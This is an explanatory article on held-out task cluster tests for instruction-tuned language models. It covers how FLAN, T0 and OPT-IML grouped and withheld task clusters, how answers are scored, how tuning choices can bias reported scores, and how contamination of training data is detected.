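# Held-out task clusters as a test of instruction-tuned generalisation

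## What the test is and what it was built to show

The held-out task cluster test checks whether a language model can do kinds of task that its instruction training did not cover. Researchers train a model on written instructions for many kinds of task, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, but leave one kind out, then test the model on it. A good score usually counts as evidence that the model can follow instructions for tasks it has never met. The test took shape in 2021, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents it as the check on whether tuning carries over to unseen tasks.

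Instruction tuning starts with a base model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a request, a base model may continue the text instead of doing what was asked. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the base model was asked to translate "The dog runs." into French. It responded with "The dog runs after the cat", which is a valid continuation of the sentence but not a translation.

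Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training meant to change this behaviour. Each exercise consists of an instruction, an input and the correct answer, and training adjusts the model to make the correct answer more probable. Wei and colleagues at Google called their tuned model FLAN. Tuning it took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

Writing thousands of exercises by hand would be expensive, so researchers reuse existing datasets. A dataset is a collection of examples with answers, such as BoolQ, which pairs short passages with yes/no questions. Researchers turn each example into an instruction using a template, a fixed wording with gaps for the example's fields. A task cluster is a group of datasets that the researchers judge to test the same kind of task. The most important cluster in the history of the test is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding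 whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. FLAN's NLI cluster held seven datasets.

In one item from that cluster, the prompt opens with a transcript in which somebody talks about riding an exercise bike and ends, "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The question that follows is whether one can conclude from the paragraph that "she really enjoys it". The permitted answers are "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say", and the correct one is "No". This prompt is zero-shot because it contains no worked examples; a few-shot prompt would include several before the question.

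The plain English matters because it can describe a task the model hasn't been trained on. T5, an earlier Google model, received little more than a tag with the dataset's name, followed by the two sentences. Such a tag is useful only to a model that has already trained on that dataset.

### From new examples to new kinds of task

Machine learning researchers have long kept training data and test data apart, usually by training a model on most of a dataset and testing it on the rest. If the dataset consists of sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI), a high score shows that the model can handle new pairs, but it is not evidence that the model can summarise an article.

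*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of generalisation. In example-level generalisation, a model learns a mapping M(x) = y from the inputs to the outputs of one task, and is then tested on new inputs from the same task. In task-level generalisation, the mapping becomes M(I, x) = y, where I is the written instruction, and the model is tested on tasks that do not appear in the training set. The mapping includes the instruction because nothing else would indicate what to do with x.

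Holding out a whole cluster is stricter than holding out a single dataset, because two datasets can pose the same task. Bosma and Wei (2021) explain in *Introducing FLAN* that training on one question-answering dataset might help a model with another, so they withheld every dataset of the same kind, with extra rules for clusters that resemble each other. This requires tuning a separate model for each cluster under test.

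The older practice of fine-tuning a model for one task requires many labelled examples and a separate stored copy of the model's weights for each task. A user who types a request has no labelled examples, and the request is rarely one of the training tasks. People are good at doing unfamiliar tasks from written instructions. When Mishra and colleagues gave independent annotators the instructions for 12 tasks, the annotators answered more than 96% of 240 items correctly. A held-out score is an attempt to measure the same ability in a model.

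A held-out task is still an academic stand-in for a user's request. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) distinguish research on unseen tasks, which have clear boundaries between them, from research on unseen instructions. Researchers in the second group train models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT on varied requests without task boundaries and test them on the kinds of requests users make. NLI is an established research task with clear-cut answers, so success on it may not carry over to a request for help with a letter.

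### Origins, and FLAN's claim

The parts of the test were developed within about a year. Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CrossFit*, collected 160 tasks and defined eight ways of dividing them into seen and unseen. One division held out eight NLI tasks and trained on 57 other classification tasks. The models could still train on a handful of labelled examples from each unseen task, so the score measured fast learning more than instruction following. Mishra and colleagues built Natural Instructions, a set of 61 tasks with the instructions researchers had originally written for crowdworkers. They reported that a model given the instructions did 19% better on unseen tasks than one without them.

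FLAN applied the zero-shot version of the test to a much larger model. At almost the same time, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, a single model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and four kinds of task held out together. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) then expanded the collection to 1,616 tasks of 76 types and reserved 12 of those types, containing 154 tasks, for testing.

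FLAN made the test famous. Wei and colleagues took a base model of 137 billion parameters and 62 datasets sorted into 12 clusters, and tuned the model repeatedly, leaving out a different cluster each time. With no worked examples given to either model, FLAN scored higher than GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets. Bosma and Wei report that tuning improved on zero-shot prompting in 21 of the 25 cases.

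The count of datasets on which FLAN beat GPT-3 depends on scoring choices. For each dataset, it uses the template that did best on a small development set. The count also changed once without any change to either model. Wei and colleagues first scored FLAN on a different set of TriviaQA questions from the one GPT-3's developers had used. On the matching set, FLAN averaged 66.5% against GPT-3's 64.3%, and the count rose to 20.

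### How answers become scores

"Scored higher" can mean several things, and the studies do not all mean the same one. These are the terms they rely on:

- Accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly.
- Exact match counts a written answer as correct only if its text is identical to a reference answer.
- ROUGE-L gives partial credit to generated text, according to the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on the mat", they share five words out of six, for a score of about 0.83.
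- Rank classification is a way of obtaining an answer: the evaluator computes the probability the model gives to each listed option and takes the highest. The model cannot then answer outside the list.
- The random-guess baseline is the expected score from choosing blindly among the options, 50% with two and 33.3% with three.

The comparison with guessing deserves more attention than it tends to get. On the first round of ANLI, an NLI dataset whose makers wrote items to fool existing models, FLAN averaged 47.7% across its templates. Its base model scored 39.6%, and a model trained directly on NLI data reached 57.4%. FLAN improved on its base model, but guessing would produce 33.3%, which is most of FLAN's score. Free-text tasks have no equivalent chance score, so Wang and colleagues used crude substitutes, such as a program that copies the input as its answer.

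### Three readings of a good score

When a tuned model beats its base model by a wide margin on a held-out cluster, there are at least three possible explanations: the model learned to follow instructions, it learned what an answer should look like, or it could already do the task and tuning brought out that ability.

Wei and colleagues designed the test with the first in mind, and it remains a common view. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) says that models achieve strong results on unseen tasks "simply by understanding the instruction". Mishra and colleagues offer some support. Adding training tasks steadily improved their model's performance on unseen tasks when it could see the instructions, but brought no gain without them.

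Held-out tests count a right answer as correct however the model arrives at it. FLAN failed when asked for the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. These are anecdotes, but Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested experimentally whether models follow instructions or just do the familiar task. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models ordinary multiple-choice questions, and then the same questions with an instruction to choose an incorrect option. On a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) still gave the correct answer to 95.7% of the items it had first got right. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the figure was 4.2%. Large models can evidently follow the instruction even when it conflicts with their habit of answering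 correctly. The usual held-out test would not have revealed this difference, because its instructions ask for the answer a competent model would give anyway. Farajidizaji and Raina make this point specifically about FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions.

A less flattering explanation is that instruction tuning teaches the model the answer format. A base model that responds to a yes/no question by continuing the passage scores zero, even if it understood the passage. Once it learns to reply "yes" or "no", its score jumps, even if it picks between them at random. Kung and Peng measured the size of this effect with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and the Super-NaturalInstructions data. After tuning on one example per task, the share of classification answers that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%. Exact match rose from 12.78% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by a program that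 guessed among the valid labels.

They also replaced the task definitions with bare lists of the possible labels, in both training and testing, and the model did almost as well on classification. The larger LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, behaved similarly, scoring 59.2% with full definitions and 56.6% with the labels alone. This is strong evidence that format can account for most of a gain, but it doesn't show that format accounts for all of it, since with 200 examples per task the T5 model reached 52%, well above the guesser's score.

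The model may still have had the ability before tuning began. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect training data for question answering. A model can therefore have seen a task in pretraining even if the task was left out of tuning. The superficial alignment hypothesis generalises this idea. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while later training mostly teaches it which style of response to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant perspective.

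For a long time the superficial alignment hypothesis was too vague to test properly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define it in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They first define the complexity of a task T, written C(T, δ | θ), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ on the task when it has access to a model with weights θ. The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once a base model is available.

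On grade-school maths problems, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte seems too little to teach arithmetic, so the skill must have been in the weights already. But post-training did more than uncover it. For the smaller SmolLM3, the best score the researchers could reach rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it, though the post-training data included the benchmark's own training problems.

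Comparisons of base and tuned models give different results for large and small models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of grade-school maths problems and the tuned version 91.5%. On a harder set, tuning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.0% to 67.2%. The base and tuned models used different sampling methods, so small gaps are weak evidence.

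*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that the Qwen-2.5 base models can follow instructions before any instruction tuning, so it is no longer safe to assume that a base model will simply continue the text of a prompt. If a model could already follow instructions, tuning may have contributed little to a good zero-shot score afterwards.

The explanations can overlap, since learning the answer format is one way of bringing out an existing ability, but they lead to different predictions. If format is responsible, a guesser restricted to valid labels should score close to the tuned model. If the ability was already present, the base model should match the tuned model once it sees a few worked examples. If the tuned model follows instructions, changing the instruction while keeping the input the same should change the answer. A held-out score alone includes none of these comparisons. Webson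 and colleagues claimed only that training on prompted tasks improves results on held-out tasks, and stayed "agnostic" as to why.

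## Grouping tasks and choosing what to hold out

Before anyone tunes a model for this test, somebody has to decide which datasets pose the same kind of task, and that decision limits what a high score can mean. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the available datasets.
2. Assign each dataset to one or more clusters.
3. Choose the clusters to test.
4. Take those clusters out of the tuning mixture (the full set of datasets and templates for instruction tuning), along with any other clusters that closely resemble them.
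5. Tune the base model on what is left.
6. Test the tuned model on the chosen clusters.

Most of the difficulty is in assigning datasets to clusters and deciding which clusters are too alike. Wei and colleagues used accepted categories where they could, but still acknowledged "a degree of subjectivity" in their clustering. Webson and colleagues called task categorisation "fuzzy".

### What counts as unseen

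Some earlier studies held out only the dataset itself, where Wei and colleagues held out its whole cluster. To state the two rules exactly, write M for the tuning mixture and C(D) for the set of clusters to which a dataset D belongs:

- Dataset rule: D is unseen if D ∉ M.
- Cluster rule: D is unseen only if C(D) ∩ C(D′) = ∅ for every dataset D′ in M.

In words, the cluster rule requires that no dataset in the mixture share a cluster with D.

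Take SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for NLI. An item of this kind might pair "A man is playing a guitar on stage" with "A man is performing music", where the second sentence follows from the first. Suppose the mixture contains no SNLI pairs. Whether SNLI is unseen then depends on the rule and on what else the mixture contains:

| Also in the mixture | Dataset rule | Cluster rule | Cluster rule, with near relatives also barred |
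|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, another NLI dataset | Unseen | Seen | Seen |
| Paraphrase pairs, but no NLI | Unseen | Unseen | Seen |
| Sentiment data only | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |

MNLI and SNLI use the same three-way classification task with different sentences. A model could be trained on 30,000 MNLI pairs, the most that Wei and colleagues took from any dataset, and SNLI would still count as unseen under a rule that excludes only the test dataset from training.

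Paraphrase data is harder to place because it overlaps with NLI. Two sentences are paraphrases if each follows from the other, so a true paraphrase pair is also an example of inference in both directions. Wei and colleagues gave paraphrase detection its own cluster because researchers have usually treated it separately from NLI. The cluster rule alone would have let them train on paraphrase data when testing NLI, but they removed it, and they removed NLI data when testing paraphrase detection. They made a similar exception for a small cluster that combines reading comprehension with commonsense reasoning. They removed it when testing either of those skills, and removed both of those skills' clusters when testing the combined cluster.

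Sentiment data, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, is the easy case because it has little in common with NLI and doesn't seem to help much. When Wei and colleagues added clusters to a mixture one at a time, the average score on three held-out clusters, including NLI, rose with every addition except sentiment analysis.

A lenient hold-out rule could raise SNLI scores substantially. Guessing gives 33.3%, which is also what FLAN's base model scored with no worked examples. FLAN, trained without NLI or paraphrase data, averaged 43.0%, while a model trained on SNLI reached 91.3%.

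Even under FLAN's strict version, some training datasets closely resembled held-out ones. WNLI, one of its NLI datasets, takes coreference puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to, and rewrites them as sentence pairs. Winogrande, a large set of similar puzzles, belonged to the coreference cluster, which stayed in the training mixture during NLI testing. Listing WNLI under both clusters would have solved the problem, and the cluster rule allows it, but Wei and colleagues put each dataset in only one cluster.

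The reading comprehension cluster also stayed in the training data. One FLAN prompt for BoolQ contains a passage, the words "Can we conclude that" followed by a question, and the answer options yes and no. A FLAN prompt for RTE, an NLI dataset, has the same parts, but with a statement in place of the question. A model trained on the BoolQ prompt has therefore had something close to practice for the RTE prompt.

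### Two meanings of "NLI held out"

Webson and colleagues drew the boundaries differently for T0. They thought grouping by content made more sense in principle, because history and physics exams are different tasks, and whether either is multiple choice matters less. But they could not find a usable boundary around a content category such as commonsense reasoning, a label other researchers had applied to everything from cultural norms to grade-school science. They instead grouped question-answering datasets by format, for example by whether the model chooses from a list or copies a phrase from a passage. This did not settle every case. Their discussion places ARC, a set of school science questions, under multiple-choice question answering, but their table of datasets lists it under closed-book question answering, which means answering from memory.

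Grouping by format can also leave training and held-out tasks that require related skills. T0's designers held out coreference resolution but trained the model on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require working out what expressions refer to. They put Quoref in a question-answering cluster because its answers are phrases from the passage. Webson and colleagues recognised that question-answering datasets could contain coreference or inference questions, but considered it impractical to inspect every dataset and remove them.

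"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" held out natural language inference (NLI) because most people find it intuitive to classify sentence pairs, even though they have never practised it. It held out coreference resolution and word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses) for the same reason. The fourth held-out task was sentence completion, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. It was held out because it might be too close to NLI. Deciding what plausibly happens next is a loose form of inference, and most NLI datasets do not clearly separate strict deduction from plausible inference.

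The table of datasets, however, shows that every version of T0 was trained on three paraphrase datasets, MRPC, QQP and PAWS. Webson and colleagues gave two reasons for including them. First, NLI is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, while paraphrases must follow from each other. When one of the team read through ANLI and RTE, almost none of the pairs in which one sentence followed from the other were also paraphrases. Second, earlier research had found that training a model on QQP before RTE lowered its RTE score.

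These arguments are reasonable but inconclusive. The first shows that the correct answers to the two tasks differ, but a model could still learn from paraphrase data to compare two sentences and judge how they relate, which is much of what NLI requires. The QQP finding concerns a model later trained on RTE, and T0 never was. A direct test would tune one model with paraphrase data and another without it, then compare their NLI scores. Neither the FLAN study nor the T0 study reports such a test.

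FLAN removed paraphrase data before testing NLI but kept the commonsense cluster, which included StoryCloze, HellaSwag and COPA. T0 kept paraphrase data and removed those three datasets, which it classed as sentence completion. Both kinds of task are related to NLI, so the two held-out NLI tests are different. FLAN scored higher than T0 on ANLI and lower on RTE and CB, another NLI dataset, but the published results are not enough to determine how much of this comes from the different exclusions.

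### One model or many

FLAN needed a separately tuned model for each held-out cluster, and each model took about 60 hours to tune on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. Wei and colleagues evaluated ten clusters, which at that rate comes to about 600 hours, or 76,800 core-hours. T0 was a much smaller model, but a single run took 27 hours on 512 cores, or about 13,800 core-hours, compared with about 7,700 for one FLAN run. However, one T0 run was enough to test four kinds of task.

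The many-model design gives each test the fullest possible training mixture, since only the tested cluster and its near relatives are missing. Its drawback is that "FLAN" is then a family of models. The reported NLI and translation scores, for example, come from two different models, each trained on the task used to test the other, so nobody could use a single model that had achieved both scores.

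T0's scores all come from one model, so readers can see whether the same training helps with several unfamiliar tasks at once. A single model can also be tested later on new material, and Webson and colleagues ran T0 on 14 further tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks contributed by many researchers. The drawback is a narrower training mixture, because it has to leave out all four held-out tasks at once. The main T0 model was also trained without any dataset that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, to make the comparison with GPT-3 fair.

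Two further versions put some of these datasets back into the training mixture. T0+ added ten that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, most of them question answering, and T0++ added six more, including WiC, the only word sense dataset in the study. Median accuracy on WiC was 57.2% for T0, 55.5% for T0+ and 70.0% for T0++, compared with 50% for guessing. The T0++ score does not measure generalisation to a new kind of task, because T0++ was trained on WiC.

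None of the three training mixtures included RTE, yet the median score on it was 81.2% for T0, 65.0% for T0+ and 84.8% for T0++. (Webson and colleagues write that the median rose on every held-out NLI dataset between T0 and T0+, which does not match their full table of results.) Two models trained without the same cluster can score very differently on it because of what else they were trained on.

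A single model tuned on a broad enough mixture can also compete with FLAN's specialised ones. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tuned one model of 175 billion parameters on about 1,500 tasks with NLI held out. It averaged 63.9% on SNLI, against 43.0% for the FLAN model whose mixture left out only NLI and paraphrase data. The base models differ, so this is not a clean comparison of the two designs, but a model can evidently still perform well when several clusters are held out together.

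### OPT-IML's three levels

The OPT-IML study replaced the choice between seen and unseen with a scale. Iyer and colleagues, at Meta, combined eight existing collections into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories. They then tested their models at three distances from the tuning data. With SNLI as the example, the levels would be:

- Fully held out: the mixture contains no NLI data.
- Partially held out: the mixture contains other NLI datasets, such as MNLI, but not SNLI.
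- Fully supervised: the mixture contains SNLI's training examples, and the test uses new SNLI examples.

The fully held-out level corresponds to FLAN's cluster rule, the partially held-out level to the dataset rule, and the fully supervised level to ordinary example-level testing. Reporting all three shows where a change in tuning helps.

One experiment varied the number of tuning tasks from 16 to 1,024. Scores improved most on fully and partially held-out tasks and stayed about the same on fully supervised ones, even as the model trained on more tasks from the same categories. This supports testing at more than one distance from the training tasks, since testing only on fully supervised tasks would have shown little benefit from the extra training tasks.

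The levels are less helpful for comparing raw scores. In one configuration of the 30-billion-parameter model, grammar correction scored 86.1 ROUGE-L although its category was fully held out, while dialogue scored only 16.1 although the model had trained on the same datasets. A corrected sentence shares most of its words with the faulty one, so copying the input earns a high score, whereas a good reply in dialogue can take many forms. It is more useful to compare two models on the same task.

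To combine the collections, Iyer and colleagues had to decide how broad each category should be. They merged "hate speech detection" with "toxic language detection", and used one broad question-answering category where some collections had several narrow ones. Broad categories make the fully held-out test stricter, because holding one out removes more data from the mixture. Iyer and colleagues also deleted templates that changed the task, such as those that turned question answering into question writing. FLAN's mixture had included up to three of these reversed templates per dataset, and its sentiment cluster included requests to write a film review. A reversed template puts one kind of task in a cluster named after another, so removing clusters by name may leave some of the tested task in the training mixture.

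One source of text can also supply tasks in different categories. To keep the tuning and evaluation tasks from sharing a source, the team searched for matching passages and inspected suspicious pairs by hand.

### Why tuning choices need their own clusters

Instruction tuning involves many choices, such as how many examples to take from each dataset and when to stop training. Researchers usually try several settings and keep the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test clusters, that score will be too high, even though no test example was in the tuning mixture.

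Suppose nine settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. This bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

Iyer and colleagues tried nine settings for the cap on how heavily a large dataset counts in the mixture. On stereotype detection, a fully held-out category, the score with no worked examples was 60.2 with a cap of 256, 47.9 with a cap of 1,024 and 58.9 with a cap of 4,096. These scores follow no sensible pattern, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. If someone chose the cap by its stereotype detection score and then reported that score as a held-out result, the result would probably be partly due to luck.

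The problem remains even with different examples from the same cluster. A team could choose settings on half of RTE and test on the other half, but those settings would still suit NLI. The test is supposed to measure performance on a kind of task that played no part in building the model.

Webson and colleagues avoided this by choosing among saved versions of T0 by their scores on the training tasks. This keeps the test clusters out of the selection, but scores on training tasks are a poor predictor of scores on unseen ones, as the OPT-IML experiment with 16 to 1,024 tuning tasks showed.

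It is better to divide the clusters into three groups, for tuning, development and final testing. Researchers then make their choices using the development clusters, which the model was not tuned on either, and look at the test clusters only at the end. Iyer and colleagues reserved 35 of their evaluation tasks for development and based their choices on the average over all three levels. Reserving whole clusters is safer than reserving individual tasks, because settings that work well on a development task can also suit a test task of the same kind.

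### How much closeness matters

All these rules assume that a model scores higher when its tuning data is closer to the test. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, as part of a larger study of how closely tuned models' scores follow those of their base models. They rebuilt part of FLAN's mixture and used it to tune Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

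The first comparison covered three groups of tasks: four whose training data was in the mixture, three new ones from the same clusters, and six from outside FLAN's clusters. Subtracting the chance score from each result in the full tables and averaging gives about 33 points for the first group, 19 for the second and 9 for the third. Closeness to the training tasks is only one possible reason for these differences, because the groups contain different tasks and some may be harder.

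The second experiment kept the test tasks the same and changed the mixture. The test tasks were MNLI and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Both belong to FLAN's NLI cluster. The accuracies below are averages over three tuning runs with different random seeds:

| Tuning mixture | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation tasks only | 54.3% | 37.6% |
| All clusters except NLI | 66.3% | 51.2% |
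| All clusters except NLI, plus the other of the two NLI datasets | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| All clusters except NLI, plus the tested dataset's own training data | 74.4% | 64.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

The averages rise steadily as the mixture gets closer to the test, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the trend was not statistically significant. They suggest, plausibly, that two test tasks were too few. That also makes the experiment too small to measure the size of the effect.

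The table gives a rough estimate of how much a lenient rule raises scores. A training mixture of everything except NLI satisfies the cluster rule, while a mixture that adds one other NLI dataset satisfies only the dataset rule. Adding that dataset raised the score by an average of 1.7 points on QNLI and 5.3 on MNLI. On MNLI, the score rose in all three runs, by between 1.8 and 12.0 points. On QNLI, it rose by 7.6 points in one run, barely changed in another and fell by 2.7 in the third.

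Adding the classification and question-answering clusters to a mixture of text-generation tasks produced the largest gain, 12.0 points on QNLI and 13.6 on MNLI. This gain may have little to do with inference. Part of it could come from learning the answer format, since a model trained only on translation, summarisation and similar tasks has not been trained to pick an answer from a list.

The order also did not hold in the smaller Llama 2 model (7B). It scored 49.7% on MNLI with QNLI in the mixture and 48.8% with MNLI's own training data there instead. That result comes from one run. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, but left it out of their analysis because its answer formats were hard to score.

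### Measuring similarity instead of judging it

The experiment used FLAN's human-defined categories to decide which tasks were similar. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that measuring similarity might reveal different relationships between the tasks.

One way to group tasks is to compare their datasets' text, for instance by converting each example into a list of numbers, so that examples with similar meanings get similar lists, and measuring the distance between datasets. This takes little compute, but the distances may reflect subject rather than task. Two datasets drawn from Wikipedia may look alike even if one asks for summaries and the other for yes/no answers. Two NLI datasets may look different if one takes its sentence pairs from film reviews and the other from medical notes.

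The other is to measure transfer, meaning how much training on one dataset helps with another. The transfer from dataset A to dataset B can be written as

s(A → B) = (score on B after tuning on A) − (score on B before tuning).

This is closer to what the test's designers worry about, and it can differ by direction. In the Llama 2 experiment, adding MNLI to the mixture raised the QNLI score by 1.7 points, while adding QNLI raised the MNLI score by 5.3. The figures are too noisy to prove that the asymmetry is real, but categories drawn up by people could not represent it, because sharing a cluster has no direction.

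Measuring transfer between every pair of datasets takes a lot of compute. For FLAN's 62 datasets, it would require tuning 62 models and testing each on the other 61 datasets, for a total of 3,782 scores. For the 1,991 tasks in OPT-IML, the total would be almost four million. Pairwise scores would also miss cases in which two datasets help with a third only in combination.

A more basic difficulty is that the held-out test is supposed to detect transfer between tasks. If researchers removed every dataset that helped with NLI, they would remove the generalisation they set out to find and almost guarantee a low score. Human categories are imperfect, but researchers can set them before anyone knows which datasets help. Similarity measurements are more useful as a supplement. Researchers could keep the human categories and report, beside each held-out score, how close the nearest dataset in the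 training mixture was. For NLI, such a report would have listed paraphrase pairs for T0 and story endings for FLAN.

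## Checking whether held-out tasks leaked into training

Holding out a cluster keeps its datasets out of the tuning mixture, but they may still appear in the base model's pretraining text. FLAN's base model was pretrained on about 2.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, which nobody had sorted into clusters. If that text included a test item, the model may have reproduced a memorised answer instead of working it out. The tuning mixture can also contain relevant material under another name. Both are contamination, which means that test examples or close equivalents appear in any of the model's training data.

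### Four kinds of leak

The simplest leak is an exact copy of a test item in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found many such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. The developers had reported a score on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, but at least 49.5% of the puzzles were also in the data for the model's reinforcement learning, a later round of training that rewards good answers. The developers have since fixed the error.

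Two datasets can also share source passages even when their tasks differ. Iyer and colleagues note that question answering and question rewriting tasks can come from a single source. The training data for a model tuned on the rewriting task may therefore have included the test questions without their answers.

A reworded item is harder to spot. One problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs per day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, making $18 a day. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to reword the problem so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and she "consumes three", which leaves the answer unchanged.

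Finally, the training data may contain the held-out task in another form, as with FLAN's BoolQ and RTE prompts. One of T0's NLI prompts also reads like a yes/no question about a passage. It gives the premise, then asks "Based on the previous passage, is it true that", followed by the hypothesis. Given a paragraph on the Danube, a model needs the same reading skill to judge the statement "The Danube flows through Hungary" as to answer the question "Does the Danube flow through Hungary?"

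Webson and colleagues tuned T0++ on BoolQ while holding out NLI. T0++'s median score was 3.4 to 19.9 points higher than T0+'s on each of the five NLI datasets. They added five other datasets at the same time as BoolQ, so BoolQ's share of the gain is unknown.

A cluster split prevents only some of these leaks, and only in the tuning mixture:

| Kind of leak | Does a cluster split keep it out of the tuning mixture? |
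|---|---|
| Same test items | Yes, if every copy of the dataset has the right label |
| Same passages under another task | No |
| Reworded test items | Only where they sit in datasets from the held-out cluster |
| Same task in disguise | No |

The condition in the first row matters when researchers merge collections. Popular datasets such as SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, appeared in almost all the collections that Iyer and colleagues combined. If one collection lists a dataset under a different category from the others, removing the cluster by name leaves a copy in the training data.

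### Matching runs of words

The standard way to search for leaks is n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The procedure is:

1. Split a test example into words.
2. Choose a value for n.
3. List every n-gram in the example. An example of L words has L − n + 1 of them.
4. Search the training text for each one.
5. Label the example "dirty" if any of its n-grams turns up, and "clean" if none does.
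6. Score the model on the clean examples alone and compare the result with its score on the full set.

The sentence "A man is playing a guitar on stage" has eight words, so with n set to 5 it has four n-grams, the first of which is "a man is playing a". A web page that contains "a man is playing a piano in the lobby" makes the example dirty, although the page is no help with a question about guitars. The example would stay clean if the page instead contained "a guitarist performs on stage", which means almost the same thing. Raising n produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

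*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* took its procedure from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Before training, GPT-3's developers looked for 13-grams that the training text shared with their test sets, and removed each match and a 200-character window around it. After training, they labelled test examples dirty or clean based on n-gram overlap, with n no higher than 13, and compared scores. They concluded that GPT-3 was "relatively insensitive to contamination". They also left several benchmarks out of the paper because almost every example overlapped with the training text.

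### FLAN's audit of its pretraining data

Wei and colleagues ran the second of these checks on FLAN, using the same n for each dataset as GPT-3's developers had. These are some of their results. The scores for DROP and SQuADv2, two reading comprehension datasets, are F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, and the rest are accuracy:

| Dataset | All examples | Clean examples | Score on all | Score on clean |
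|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,536 | 61 | 22.4 | 33.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 11,873 | 106 | 41.3 | 38.7 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 1,000 | 14 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 1,000 | 21 | 42.9 | 38.1 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 3,203 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 896 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| RTE | 277 | 183 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 2,515 | 76.5 | 76.3 |

More than 97% of the examples in each of the first four datasets were dirty, but Wei and colleagues judged the matches harmless because of where they fell. In DROP, 99.6% of the overlapping examples matched only in the passage that the question is about, as did 97.2% in SQuADv2. Both the question and the answer matched in just five SQuADv2 examples and no DROP examples. The two ANLI rounds take their passages from Wikipedia, and nearly all their matches were also in the passages, with few in the hypotheses that the model has to judge. Wei and colleagues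 reasoned that having seen a passage does not help a model judge a new sentence about it.

This argument is sensible for ANLI, but it depends on the hypothesis being new, which is not true of every NLI dataset. Webson and colleagues searched T0's pretraining text for premises and hypotheses separately. For ANLI, they found matches for 337 of 1,000 premises but 6 of 1,000 hypotheses. For RTE, they found matches for 156 of 3,000 hypotheses (5.2%), mostly short factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". A model that has memorised such a sentence as true might answer that it follows from the premise without using the premise.

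PIQA and ReCoRD worried Wei and colleagues more. PIQA asks for the better of two ways to achieve a practical goal, and ReCoRD asks for the name missing from a sentence about a news story. They treated both tasks as finding the best continuation, so a model that saw the complete sentence in pretraining may recall how it ends. In 93 PIQA examples, both the goal and the solution overlapped with the pretraining text. FLAN scored lower on the clean examples of both datasets, by 1.7% on PIQA and 2.7% on ReCoRD, and Wei and colleagues marked both results with an asterisk.

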